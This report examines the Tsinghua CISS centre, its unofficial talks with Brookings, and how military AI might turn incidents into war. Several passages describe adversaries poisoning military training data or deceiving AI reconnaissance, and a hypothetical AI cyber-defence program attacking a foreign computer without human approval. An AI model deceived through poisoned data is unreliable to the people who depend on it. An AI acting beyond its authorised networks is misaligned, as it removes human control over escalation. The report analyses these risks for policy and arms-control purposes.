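# The Tsinghua Case for US–China Talks on Military AI

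## The Tsinghua centre, its talks with Brookings and the idea of crisis stability

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019 its scholars have studied how artificial intelligence (AI) affects relations between the Chinese and American armed forces. Several of them have concluded that an AI system that fails, or that the other side misreads, could start a war neither government wants. They want the two governments to talk and agree on specific precautions before anything goes wrong. They have argued for this in essays and policy papers, and in a long series of unofficial meetings with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington.

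Military AI includes programs that sort satellite pictures for a general as well as drones that choose their own targets. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which members of both delegations wrote together, Sisson describes AI models as software that armed forces build into sensors, data systems and command networks.

### The centre and its people

Tsinghua founded CISS on 7 November 2018. Its founding chair is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. According to Gardels in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, she also chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Da Wei, a professor of international relations, now directs the centre. On AI, foreigners hear most often from Xiao Qian, a deputy director who has taken part in the Brookings talks from the start. Sun Chenghao, a fellow who, according to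 ChinaFile, heads the centre's programme on the United States and Europe, writes on nuclear weapons and on uses of AI that both sides might forbid. Dong Ting, another fellow, works on technology and on security problems beyond the traditional military ones, and joined the talks in September 2023 through the group that compares the two sides' terminology.

The centre also draws on scholars it does not employ. Xiao estimates that the Chinese pool has twenty to thirty experts, not all of whom attend every round. The delegation that CISS sent to Geneva in June 2026 included Qi Haotian of Peking University, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, a specialist in military law and a former teacher at the Chinese military's National Defense University (CISS, 2026). Lu Chuanying, who has written for the project since its early years, is now at Tongji University in Shanghai. These experts disagree among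 themselves. In January 2025 Lu said publicly that the current technical path would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in every area. Xiao, on the same panel, replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe the opposite and that the debate in China is fierce.

CISS is a university think tank, not a government body, but it has close ties to the government. According to its *Support Us* page, it runs mainly on donations and welcomes commissioned research. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of signed essays (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), lists the ministries of Foreign Affairs, Science and Technology, and Finance among those that commission research from CISS. The head of the centre's management committee is a deputy secretary of the university's Communist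 Party committee, according to the CISS staff list. In its statement of purpose, CISS says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". It also has contacts with the military. The Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, attended a seminar on governing military AI that the centre held in July 2026 (CISS, 2026).

These ties to the government don't turn the essays into official statements, but they do affect how useful some of them are as evidence. Readers learn little from Xiao's claim that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue on AI safety, because an author in that position would be unlikely to publish the opposite. Claims about how a crisis might unfold can be judged on their logic, regardless of who funds the author. The ties are also useful to Americans, who can probably learn more about what Beijing might accept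 from people with ministry contracts than from scholars whose work officials don't read.

The American participants also have government ties, since most of the senior ones once held official posts, but they criticise Washington freely. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the Biden administration's only official meeting with China on AI "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The June 2026 collection from CISS contains no comparable criticism of Beijing.

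### The talks with Brookings

The meetings between CISS and Brookings are Track II talks, which are unofficial and held between experts and former officials, unlike Track I talks, which are official and held between governments. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar, Xiao traces the meetings to July 2019, when Tsinghua held a special session on AI at its annual peace forum. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first meeting took place in Beijing that October.

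Chris Meserole, who helped to launch the talks while at Brookings, explained the American motive at the same webinar. Deep learning had just produced startling results, among them AlphaGo, a program that could beat any human at the board game Go. People in both capitals were talking about an arms race, trust was low, and the two governments communicated very little on the subject. Meserole and colleagues feared that each side would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended. They also thought that norms could spread from two powers to other countries, as they had with nuclear weapons, so it made sense to start with the two leading countries in AI.

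Two private organisations funded the dialogue: the Berggruen Institute, which publishes the magazine *Noema*, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest. By 2025 Colin Kahl, then leading the American team, was thanking only Minderoo and saying that the dialogue would not be possible without it. Kahl introduced Forrest at the webinar with a reminder that Brookings is independent and that speakers give only their own views. In his opening remarks, Forrest urged the participants to adopt the slogan "no harm to citizens".

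For the first fifteen months the participants kept both the discussions and the findings confidential. They broke the silence in December 2020, when the leaders of the two teams published paired essays in *Noema*. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, describe three day-long meetings: Beijing in October 2019, Munich in February 2020, and one online in October 2020 because of the pandemic. John Allen was then president of Brookings and is a retired general of the US Marine Corps who had commanded the international forces in Afghanistan. Allen's essay sets out the four topics on which the talks began:

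- **Off-limits targets:** whether some targets or places should be closed to AI-enabled weapons.
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to keep the use of force in proportion, and people in charge of it, so that a conflict does not grow unintentionally.
- **Off-limits data:** what data armies may use to train such weapons, and whether states should agree not to corrupt one another's training data.
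- **International norms:** what part the two countries should play in setting rules for everyone else.

Fu and Allen reported some agreement, mainly on international law and human oversight, and attributed it to the experts involved, not their governments.

Meserole said that secrecy took the pressure off, and that dinners and side conversations in the early rounds built relationships that kept the group going through the years when it met online. The teams also exchanged memos before the meetings, and Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that Chinese engineers are unaware of these failures, they may conclude that China will rush its systems into service and that they had better rush too. Reading a competent Chinese memo on the subject gives them less excuse to do so, and the same is true of Chinese officers reading American memos.

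Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, introduced scenarios to the talks, starting with very simple ones. They ranged from the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon to the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. She wrote them so that no one could tell which country had suffered the accident. Later, at in-person meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals showed what each side feared most.

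Besides Allen, Kahl, Hass and Schneider, the American participants include Melanie Sisson, the Brookings scholar who drafted the framework at the centre of the joint paper, and R. David Edelman, a former official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Brookings. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy, a senior Pentagon post, under President Biden. Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He says that because the talks are unofficial, experts can look for places where policies could overlap, while both governments keep "total deniability" and may use or ignore the results. He adds that serving officials do not have time for hundred-hour discussions.

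The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The ninth took place in Munich in February 2024, shortly before the two governments opened their own official dialogue. The thirteenth met in Dubai in November 2025 with more than 30 people, and the fourteenth in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026 with more than 40. In 2019 the talks were about which targets a weapon might attack, but military AI is now one subject among several. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) lists the main subjects in Dubai as a scheme for ranking AI risks, the threat from non-state actors and the meaning of "loss of control". CISS (2026) reports that the teams also discussed biological security and how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions at the fourteenth round. The teams met again in Geneva in June 2026, between rounds,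 and in New York that September.

Almost everything known about what happens in these meetings comes from participants who want them to continue, though their accounts are not all positive. Xiao conceded in 2025 that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and to some degree limited. Hass describes the path as jagged, with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing and others bringing a sudden advance.

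CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation body in Geneva, run a similar series of talks with European experts. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers four meetings in 2024 and 2025, where participants worked through scenarios such as an AI system mistaking a civilian ship for a military one.

### Crisis stability and the terms around it

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressed to strike first or to escalate. Suppose that two neighbouring states each keep their whole air force parked on open runways, so whichever attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground. In a crisis, each commander knows that waiting may mean losing every plane, and that the other commander is thinking the same. A false rumour of take-offs could start a war that nobody wanted. Putting the planes in concrete shelters would provide crisis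 stability. The two states would still have the same quarrel, but both commanders could wait to find out whether the rumour was true.

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missiles hidden in submarines are the usual example. A nuclear power that trusts its second strike can wait out an alarm without launching, but one that doubts it may feel pressure to launch before its weapons are destroyed. Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, uses the familiar term for this problem, the "use it or lose it" dilemma.

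A government can use its surviving missiles only if it can order their launch. It therefore depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which it detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends its orders. Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, points out that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and doubts that anyone could separate the two.

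That overlap is one way for a limited war to become a nuclear one. For example, a navy might jam a satellite to cut off enemy ships when the enemy also uses that satellite to pass nuclear orders. The enemy may take the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack. Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but the other sees the act as more threatening than intended. Accidental escalation starts from malfunction, error or unauthorised action, without any decision by leaders to widen the conflict, as when a wiring fault launches a missile that sinks a foreign ship. Better engineering helps prevent such a launch, but it does not prevent the enemy from misreading the jamming, which involves no equipment failure.

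A single incident can involve both an accident and a misreading. If the country that lost the ship answers with one limited strike and its opponent mistakes it for the start of a campaign, the accident has led to a misreading within a few hours. Participants in the talks do not always distinguish the terms. Schneider, for example, described a game about "inadvertent escalation" that began with a mistake by an AI system.

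These dangers arise from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and provoke a response. Xiao credits the idea to the American political scientist John Herz, who set it out in 1950, and says the dilemma arises from uncertainty about what others intend. Allen had used the same term in 2020 for the contest over AI weapons. Qi thinks the term is too mild because China and the United States both hope that the new technology will change the balance in their favour, and are not merely trying to protect what they have. The disagreement matters in practice because reassurance can sometimes ease fear but mostly does not curb ambition.

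Rival states usually reassure each other through confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Dong Ting recalls in the June 2026 collection that the two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that it settled none of their basic disputes but several times gave leaders a few hours to think.

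Kahl uses the terms "crisis instability" and "inadvertent escalation". The Chinese authors mostly write about strategic stability and miscalculation, and the difference is not only one of translation. Strategic stability is the broader condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to start a nuclear war or to race for an advantage. In talks that the Carnegie Endowment arranged among American, Chinese and Japanese experts, the term covered both crisis stability and arms race stability. Many Chinese writers have used it more broadly still. Zhao (2018), in *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability*, explains that Chinese strategists traditionally applied the term to the whole relationship between two countries, including politics and diplomacy, and that more of them now mean a nuclear relationship in which each side is vulnerable to the other. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in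 *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, found that new technology appears to be changing the Chinese definitions again.

The two militaries have already disagreed over how much the term "strategic stability" covers. In 2017, according to China-US Focus, a website that publishes commentary on US–China relations, Chinese officers proposed a dialogue on strategic stability that would include politics, the economy, and science and technology. The Americans refused and held to a narrower agenda. A Chinese author who says that AI threatens strategic stability may therefore mean both American export controls and runaway drones, and may expect talks to deal with both.

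People can even differ on the aim of managing a crisis. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* discusses two Chinese authors, neither from the Tsinghua group, who think a show of force can be a proper way to handle a crisis as long as it stops short of war. Someone with that view can sincerely want to prevent an accidental war and still see no reason to de-escalate.

"Miscalculation" is a narrower term than "strategic stability". It covers the faulty missile and the jammed satellite fairly well, because in both cases somebody ends up with a false belief that a telephone call might correct. It does not cover the planes on the open runways, where each commander may understand the situation exactly and still have reason to strike first. Talking would not remove that reason, because the planes would still be unprotected. Qi's essay deals with both problems. It warns of escalation through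 miscalculation, and it treats the "use it or lose it" dilemma separately, proposing that both countries pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

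## How the strategists say AI could turn an incident into a war

Scholars in and around CISS think that AI could widen a conflict in two ways. A system can fail or do something its owners did not expect, and the other side can mistake the result for an attack. A system can also work as intended, finding targets so quickly that the other side has less time to think and less confidence that its own weapons would survive. Qi Haotian of Peking University has argued since 2021 that AI can unsettle relations between the two militaries through its strengths as well as its weaknesses. Engineers can reduce the failures, but if a system alarms the other side because it works well, improving it will increase the alarm.

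### Errors on the battlefield

In a 2020 essay paired with one by Allen, Fu Ying described three defects of AI weapons. She expected armies to adopt the technology because governments were unlikely to agree on a total ban, so she asked how it might go wrong.

One defect of AI weapons is that an attacker may be unable to keep a strike within its intended limits. A weapon has to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and avoid excessive damage nearby, and Fu doubted that existing AI could do this reliably. Suppose a commander sends a drone to disable a coastal radar for a few hours, but its software targets the crowded ferry terminal next to it. The other government sees dozens of dead civilians and cannot see the commander's order.

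Fu points out that a state defending itself should match its force to the seriousness of the attack. A government that follows this rule will match its reply to the destruction of the ferry terminal, but the commander only ordered a strike on a radar and will think the reply wildly excessive. The conflict has grown even though both sides tried to act in proportion. It will keep growing unless the first side admits the mistake, and the second believes the admission, before either strikes again.

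The next defect Fu describes is in the data the software learns from. Biased data can lead a program to give commanders wrong advice without anyone intending it. A rival can also tamper with the data, which specialists call data poisoning, so that officers move their forces to meet a threat that does not exist. Alex Lewis Richter, who surveyed the Chinese debate for Jamestown, an American research foundation, found a related warning in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. An adversary who knows how a program weighs evidence can show it some things and hide others until it draws the wrong conclusion. That could hurt the adversary too. If a country corrupts its rival's reconnaissance to protect its own ships, the rival may mistake fishing boats for an invasion fleet.

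Fu called the last defect the ultimate challenge. People and machines have to work together, but she argued that none of the main approaches to AI could reproduce human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values. An officer who cannot see why a program recommends a strike must either trust it or ignore it, and under fire trusting it is quicker. Sun Chenghao of CISS, in his reply to Sisson, says that in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives formal approval but has little real chance to intervene. Qi has similarly argued that it hardly matters if nobody is watching an automated system while it works well, but that nobody will notice when it fails.

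AI systems reason and explain themselves far better now than in 2020, which weakens Fu's complaint that they lack common sense. Her worry about human judgement may be more justified now, because officers have more reason to defer to a program that is usually right and get less practice at catching its mistakes.

### Less time to decide

Both teams in the early talks worried that the speed of AI systems could make a conflict escalate rapidly, according to Allen's half of the 2020 essays. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), also a chapter in the CISS collection, Qi explains how the danger changes with the level of command.

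At the tactical level, where single weapons and small units fight, AI shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Qi thinks these uses are still fairly limited in scope, although an incident could grow into something larger. At the theatre level, where a commander directs all the forces in a region, both militaries want software that merges reports from ships, aircraft and satellites and helps choose which forces should strike. A hasty decision there affects many units at once. Qi fears that fighting at this speed could move too fast for human commanders to keep up, or "seduce" them into escalating.

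Speed on one side also puts pressure on the other. If one fleet in a confrontation can find and strike a ship within five minutes, while the opposing admiral needs thirty minutes to get permission from the capital, the slower fleet could lose several ships while waiting. Its admiral would therefore ask for permission in advance, or for software that may fire without asking. Once both fleets have such permission, a stray shot can draw an immediate reply, and a second exchange can follow before either capital has heard of the first. This can happen even if neither admiral is reckless and each wants only to protect a fleet from the other's speed.

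A purely defensive system can add to the pressure. Qi's example is defence against hypersonic missiles, which can fly at more than ten times the speed of sound and change course in flight. They leave so little time that a defender has good reason to let software merge the sensor reports and raise the alarm. But the software can also send a false alarm to commanders who have no time to check it.

Speed can cause escalation only if a government lets machines fire or expects people to approve strikes at the pace of machines. A government that insisted on slow approval, and accepted that it might lose ships, could still stop the exchange. Qi doubts that the United States or China would do this, because neither is willing to appear weak in military AI. He says the two countries could "win the race but lose security".

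In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that decision-makers who know AI brings extra risks might become more careful about where they use it, including in early warning and strike. Horowitz suggests that both predictions could be right at different stages of a technology's life, since people's confidence in it often differs from how well it works. On that view, the worst period is when commanders trust a system more than it deserves.

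### Accidents that look like attacks

In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that one government may take another's system failure for hostile intent, a danger she calls underappreciated. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from an unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and in a crisis that uncertainty could itself be destabilising.

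When a piloted aircraft crosses a border and fires, the other side knows that a person pulled the trigger, with or without orders, whereas an autonomous aircraft might do the same without anyone having chosen it. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* adds that even if the machine performs as intended, an adversary may not know whether its behaviour reflects what any human wanted.

This doubt may not make governments more patient, even though an innocent explanation is always available. Colin Kahl, also replying to Sisson, notes that an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that contains AI software from one that does not. The injured side may therefore have no evidence that AI was involved. A malfunction is also the obvious excuse for a government that attacked on purpose, so a true explanation sounds the same as a false one. Yuan (2026), who surveyed Chinese writing for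 the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network in Seoul, reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that because the inner workings of these systems are opaque, neither side can judge what the other's AI based a decision on or predict what it will do next.

Dong Ting of CISS makes the political part of the argument, although she writes about forged videos, not weapons. Where trust is low, she says, people assume the worst about anything that is still unclear, and AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". Someone can now make a convincing video in minutes, while experts may need days or weeks to show that it is fake. If a drone sinks a patrol boat and a forged recording of an admiral ordering the attack appears the same evening, a leader will find it very hard to tell an angry public to wait.

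Xiao's mechanism therefore works only if a government leans towards the hostile explanation and feels unable to wait for a better one. Leaders who want to avoid war could use the same uncertainty to hold back without looking weak, by accepting the other side's claim of a malfunction even if they privately doubt it.

### Finding the other side's nuclear weapons

With nuclear forces, AI could do harm by working well. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, recounts how China's leaders tried to protect a limited arsenal that could retaliate after an attack. For years China kept the number of its weapons secret, so that no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. As American sensors improved, secrecy was no longer enough, and China put missiles on submarines and mobile vehicles. The United States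 got better at detecting the submarines and worked on ways to watch the vehicles from space. It also built missile defences, which alarm Chinese experts most, because a few interceptors might be enough to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

AI could make the search much easier, because finding a missile launcher means picking out one vehicle from an enormous number of images. Even a modest improvement could remove a country's ability to retaliate. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles and its opponent could destroy 90 per cent of them in a first strike. Twenty would survive. If the opponent's defences could stop 15 of those, five would get through, and the prospect of five nuclear explosions would deter almost any government. If better reconnaissance let the opponent destroy 97 per cent, only six missiles would survive, and the defences could stop them all.

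Qi writes that the stronger side might be tempted to disarm its opponent because it could, while the weaker side could face the "use it or lose it" dilemma. Qi has also pointed out that this danger exists even if the stronger side lacks the ability, as long as the weaker side believes it has it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University similarly warns, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025), of "cognitive traps", such as the belief that AI favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first will win.

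In 2021 Qi explained the underlying problem with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Rivals can cooperate without trusting each other if they expect to meet again, because each can punish a betrayal later. For example, mutual restraint might earn each side 3 points a round, while a side that breaks it gets 5 points once and both sides then get 1 point in every later round. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one half. That threshold is the extra gain from betrayal (5 minus 3) divided by the gap between betrayal and hostility (5 minus 1). A reliable second strike keeps the chance of another round high because a country that is attacked can still hit back, while a weapon that might end the contest in one blow lowers it.

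Conventional weapons might also threaten nuclear forces. Richter cites Chinese writers who fear that swarms of AI-guided drones could get through air defences and destroy launchers, command posts or early-warning systems. Yuan reports a related worry about attacks on equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share.

Other Chinese experts doubt much of this. According to Richter, some argue that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos, and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the open ocean are too hard to hunt. No navy could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the sea. Some who take underwater drones more seriously do not see them as an American advantage, since China could build them cheaply and post them at the narrow passages that American submarines use. HCSS's *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from a Dutch research centre, lists three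 ways new technologies affect strategic stability: helping a first strike, protecting a second strike and disrupting command systems. Yuan finds Chinese experts generally confident that stability can hold, because nuclear states will harden and hide their weapons and keep spares.

The sceptics have shown that AI is unlikely to find every missile. That is more reassuring for a country with many well-hidden missiles than for one like the country in the example, where the difference between 90 and 97 per cent is decisive and neither side can measure it.

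### False alarms and launch on warning

Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The danger of a false alarm depends on whether China would wait for a nuclear weapon to explode on its territory before retaliating. If it waited, it would know whether the warning was real. A country that launches on warning instead fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack. Its leaders must decide while the reported missiles are still in flight, which gives them about half an hour at most if the missiles come from another continent. If the warning is false, the country will have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

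The US Defense Department judged in December 2024 that China was building ground and space sensors that would let it launch on warning. Richter argues that this gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI, since early warning produces a great deal of data that takes many people to interpret.

Some Chinese experts think AI would make warning safer. They fear that commanders will get more information than they can handle during a crisis. A program could screen the reports and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time to respond. It could also suggest options. Jiang says AI could help nuclear command systems react faster, detect more and recover better from damage, though he calls the technology a double-edged sword. Yuan lists similar benefits that Chinese writers expect for the armed forces as a whole, including simulations in which commanders can rehearse.

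Others worry that the program may produce unreliable results where errors matter most, because there is little good data on nuclear attacks for it to learn from. Richter also describes Chinese concern that somebody could forge recordings of senior leaders and leak them to another country's intelligence service. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argue that if fast, AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems, leaders would feel more pressure to use their weapons, because they would have little time to work out who was responsible. They think this pressure would be greatest in a country that has a policy of launching on warning.

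The same alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis because leaders are more likely to believe it, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In calm times, the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million, and an alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred. They would then estimate a 99 per cent chance that an alarm was real, although the sensors were no more accurate. Anything that makes leaders overestimate the threat, such as a forged recording or poisoned data, also makes them too ready to believe an alarm.

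AI that lowered the rate of false alarms would help in both situations. It would help less if the remaining false alarms came from the same deception that had frightened the leaders, because those alarms would seem to be independent confirmation of their fears.

Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see a no-first-use pledge as a remedy, because a country that does not plan to fire first can run a simpler command system and is under less time pressure. This works only as long as the country trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fear that AI has exposed its missiles would push it towards launching on warning. Better American reconnaissance could therefore make a Chinese false alarm more dangerous, even if China's warning system had not changed.

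### AI throughout the command system

China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Qi thinks the hardest problem is that AI can affect this decision without controlling it, because AI can enter a nuclear command system at many points between the first sensor report and the final order.

A president who alone can order a launch might depend on one program to search satellite images, another to pick out the warnings that deserve attention, a third to summarise them, a fourth to set out the options and a fifth to protect the network that carries the order. Each program has a modest task, and a person may check each one, but the president sees only what has passed through all of them. An early mistake can reach the president as an established fact, and officers who compare two reports may not know that the same faulty program produced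 both. Qi concludes that the two governments have to manage vast systems of people and machines, which is much harder than controlling a few dangerous tools.

Chinese experts largely accept that AI will enter these systems. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both sides should also consider AI's benefits. Yuan finds some agreement among Chinese specialists that no nuclear state clearly intends to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and that AI will have larger effects through warning, command and missile defence. These specialists still place little trust in AI and want people to remain central. The risks they list include errors that nobody can predict or explain, miscalculation when time is short, reliance on corrupted analysis, and autonomous weapons themselves.

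This caution extends beyond nuclear weapons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many Chinese experts had misgivings about military use of AI that was not trustworthy enough, contrary to some American accounts of Chinese thinking. They also worried about the quality of the Chinese military's data, sensors and testing. In July 2026, introducing CISS's podcast *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, Xiao left open whether AI would strengthen or erode strategic stability.

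### Sisson's four phases

Sisson wanted a general way to describe how such crises unfold. She found most discussion either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to be useful. She defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that passes through four phases.

- **Initiation** is the source of the crisis. It may be a technical failure, which could be an error that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, or a signal distorted by nature. It may also be a government's use of AI to disrupt or destroy something, either intentionally or through an accident or unauthorised act.
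- **Action** is what the AI-enabled platform then does, such as firing a missile or shutting down a network.
- **Effect** is the harm that follows, to civilians, infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment.
- **Response** is what the injured state does about it. It may repair the damage at home, fight the military that it blames, or retaliate.

Other states see the action but cannot directly see the initiation phase, so they may be unable to tell a technical failure from deliberate use. The response can also begin a new crisis if the injured state uses its own AI-enabled systems, because those systems can fail or provoke the other side.

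Sun praises Sisson's model but says that crises usually begin when several parties misread one another, rather than with one machine's failure or one government's decision. Sisson accepts that the model leaves out technical detail and politics, and says it is meant to help people think, not to predict. It is useful for tracing where a crisis might stop.

### An automated cyber defence, step by step

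Suppose that two nuclear powers, A and B, have warships facing each other near a disputed island. A's armed forces use an AI program to defend their networks. A criminal gang breaks into one of these networks and hides its location by routing the attack through a computer in B. Richter reports that Chinese analysts have a similar fear, that outsiders could use AI-enabled intrusions to set nuclear powers against each other.

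The crisis begins when the program concludes that B is attacking. It escalates only if A has allowed the program to act outside A's own networks without human approval. If the program may only block incoming traffic, the gang loses its connection and B never notices. In Sisson's terms, the source of the crisis might be a technical error, because the program blamed the wrong party, or an accidental disruption, because nobody in A decided to attack B. B has no way of knowing that it was either.

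The program takes a few seconds to disable the computer in B. The crisis continues only if that computer is important to B's military. If it belongs to a school, the crisis probably ends there. But the gang happened to use a computer at the ground station for a military communications satellite.

As a result, B's warships lose their satellite link. B also sends nuclear orders through this satellite, and Sun thinks such shared use is often impossible to avoid. If a backup takes over within a minute, B's officers will record a fault and carry on. If it does not, they must tell their leaders, during a naval confrontation, that part of the nuclear command network is down.

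B's response depends on whether its leaders believe that A was responsible, that A acted on purpose and that waiting would be dangerous. They may be right that A was responsible, since B's technicians can trace the disruption to A's military. But they may mistake a system failure for hostile intent, which is the case Xiao describes. When B complains, A's leaders may honestly deny everything, because nobody has yet told them what their program did. B's leaders can see that the denial is false and may conclude that A is lying. A telephone call would help only once A's leaders had found out the truth.

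The third belief depends on how much B trusts its second strike. If B's leaders are sure their missiles would survive an attack, they can give A a day to check its records. But if they fear A's reconnaissance could find their mobile launchers, the broken link may look like the start of a disarming strike. They may then send the launchers out of their bases and jam the satellites that A uses to watch them.

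B intends both steps as precautions, but they are also the action phase of a second crisis. A's reconnaissance software reports that missile launchers are moving, and A's commanders have just lost sight of the area. The spiral continues only if they decide that B is preparing to fire, not that B is afraid. An officer who connected the jamming with the computer that A's own program had disabled could still stop the crisis. Otherwise, A may attack the launchers. B may then have to choose between firing its remaining missiles and losing them. If B launches on warning, a false alarm at this point could start a nuclear war.

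The crisis needed seven conditions to get as far as A's misreading, counting B's three beliefs separately. If each had an even chance and none affected the others, all seven would hold about once in 128 incidents. If each had a four in five chance, all seven would hold about once in five. Those odds are invented, and Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the real ones. But a confrontation could make several of the conditions more likely at once, because commanders on alert give their systems wider permission to act, and governments that expect an attack are quicker to conclude that one is happening. The same software fault might therefore cause a minor incident in a quiet year and a war in a tense one. A safeguard that reliably prevented any one of the seven conditions would stop this sequence, however likely the other six were.

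## Why they conclude that Beijing and Washington must talk to each other

In the cyber example, either government could have prevented the crisis on its own by taking better precautions at home. The risks of military AI are therefore a reason for each rival to be careful, but they don't yet show that the two need to negotiate. To make the case for talks, the Tsinghua strategists have to show that some of the danger would remain even if both governments took careful precautions on their own.

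### The argument in steps

No member of the group sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from several essays, it runs like this:

1. China and the United States will both build AI into their armed forces, and neither will willingly fall behind.
2. Some of these systems will fail, or will alarm the other side by working well.
3. The harm depends partly on what the alarmed government thinks has happened, and a government that distrusts its rival tends to assume the worst.
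4. Neither government can correct the other's interpretation just by improving its own systems.
5. No international body can do it for them any time soon.
6. Direct talks can make such misreadings rarer, at a price both governments would accept.
7. Agreement becomes harder as the systems enter service.

If all of this is true, the two governments should talk, and soon.

Xiao Qian uses Herz's security dilemma to explain why precautions at home are not enough. In her reply to Sisson she divides the dilemma into four elements: no authority stands above states, they suspect one another, they take measures to protect themselves, and all end up less secure. She finds each element in the AI competition. No binding treaty governs the technology. American policymakers saw China's industrial plans as a threat, and Beijing saw American export controls and investment screening as an attempt at containment.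 She says governments everywhere now put security competition first, and surveys still show that people feel insecure.

According to Herz's theory, better information should ease the fear, but Xiao's evidence fits the theory only loosely. Most of it concerns trade and technology policy, and she names no Chinese military AI programme that might frighten Americans. Export controls are also an awkward example, because a government imposes them to keep something from its rival, and explaining them more clearly would not make the rival feel safer.

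Qi Haotian thinks both countries are also seeking an advantage, so his argument doesn't depend on fear. He writes that neither can deal with the "structural security challenges" of military AI "through unilateral action alone". He acknowledges that both have shown some restraint. A Pentagon directive requires weapons to leave commanders room for human judgement and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, though Chinese officers cannot watch the Pentagon apply it. China has called on all states to keep military AI under human control. But Qi thinks that recognising the same dangers won't stop a cycle in which each new deployment puts pressure on the other side.

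### What each side could do alone

The cyber example is evidence against the stronger claim that only talks between the two governments can reduce the risk. The crisis needed seven conditions, and a government acting alone could have removed four of them, through tighter limits on A's program, better security at B's ground station, a backup link and missiles that could survive an attack. Only two conditions were mistakes about intentions: B's belief that A had acted on purpose, and A's belief that B was preparing to fire.

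If each condition again has a four in five chance of holding, the whole sequence happens about once in five incidents. If the two governments worked alone and halved the chance of each of those four conditions, it would happen about once in 76. If they only talked, and halved the chance of the two mistakes, it would happen about once in 19. If they did both, it would happen about once in 305. These figures are invented, but they show that talks could be well worth having even if testing, backups and human approval reduced the risk more. Talks might also make each side more willing to take those precautions, as Chris Meserole thought the early memos on AI failures had done.

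A government can also reduce misreading without negotiating. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* recommends that each country take steps of its own to show that it does not want conflict, in the hope that the other will do the same. The steps most likely to work are easy to take at home and fit the government's existing priorities, though the institute admits that both sides find it extremely hard to begin. In the cyber example, A might announce that its network defences never act abroad without a human order. This would reassure B in quiet times if B believed it. But once the satellite link had failed, B would need to know what A's program had done in the last few minutes, which only A's records could show.

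*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) summarises proposals in which Melanie Sisson describes the same difficulty for any country attacked by an autonomous system. The case for direct contact is strongest in this situation, because one government has the facts and the other needs them within hours.

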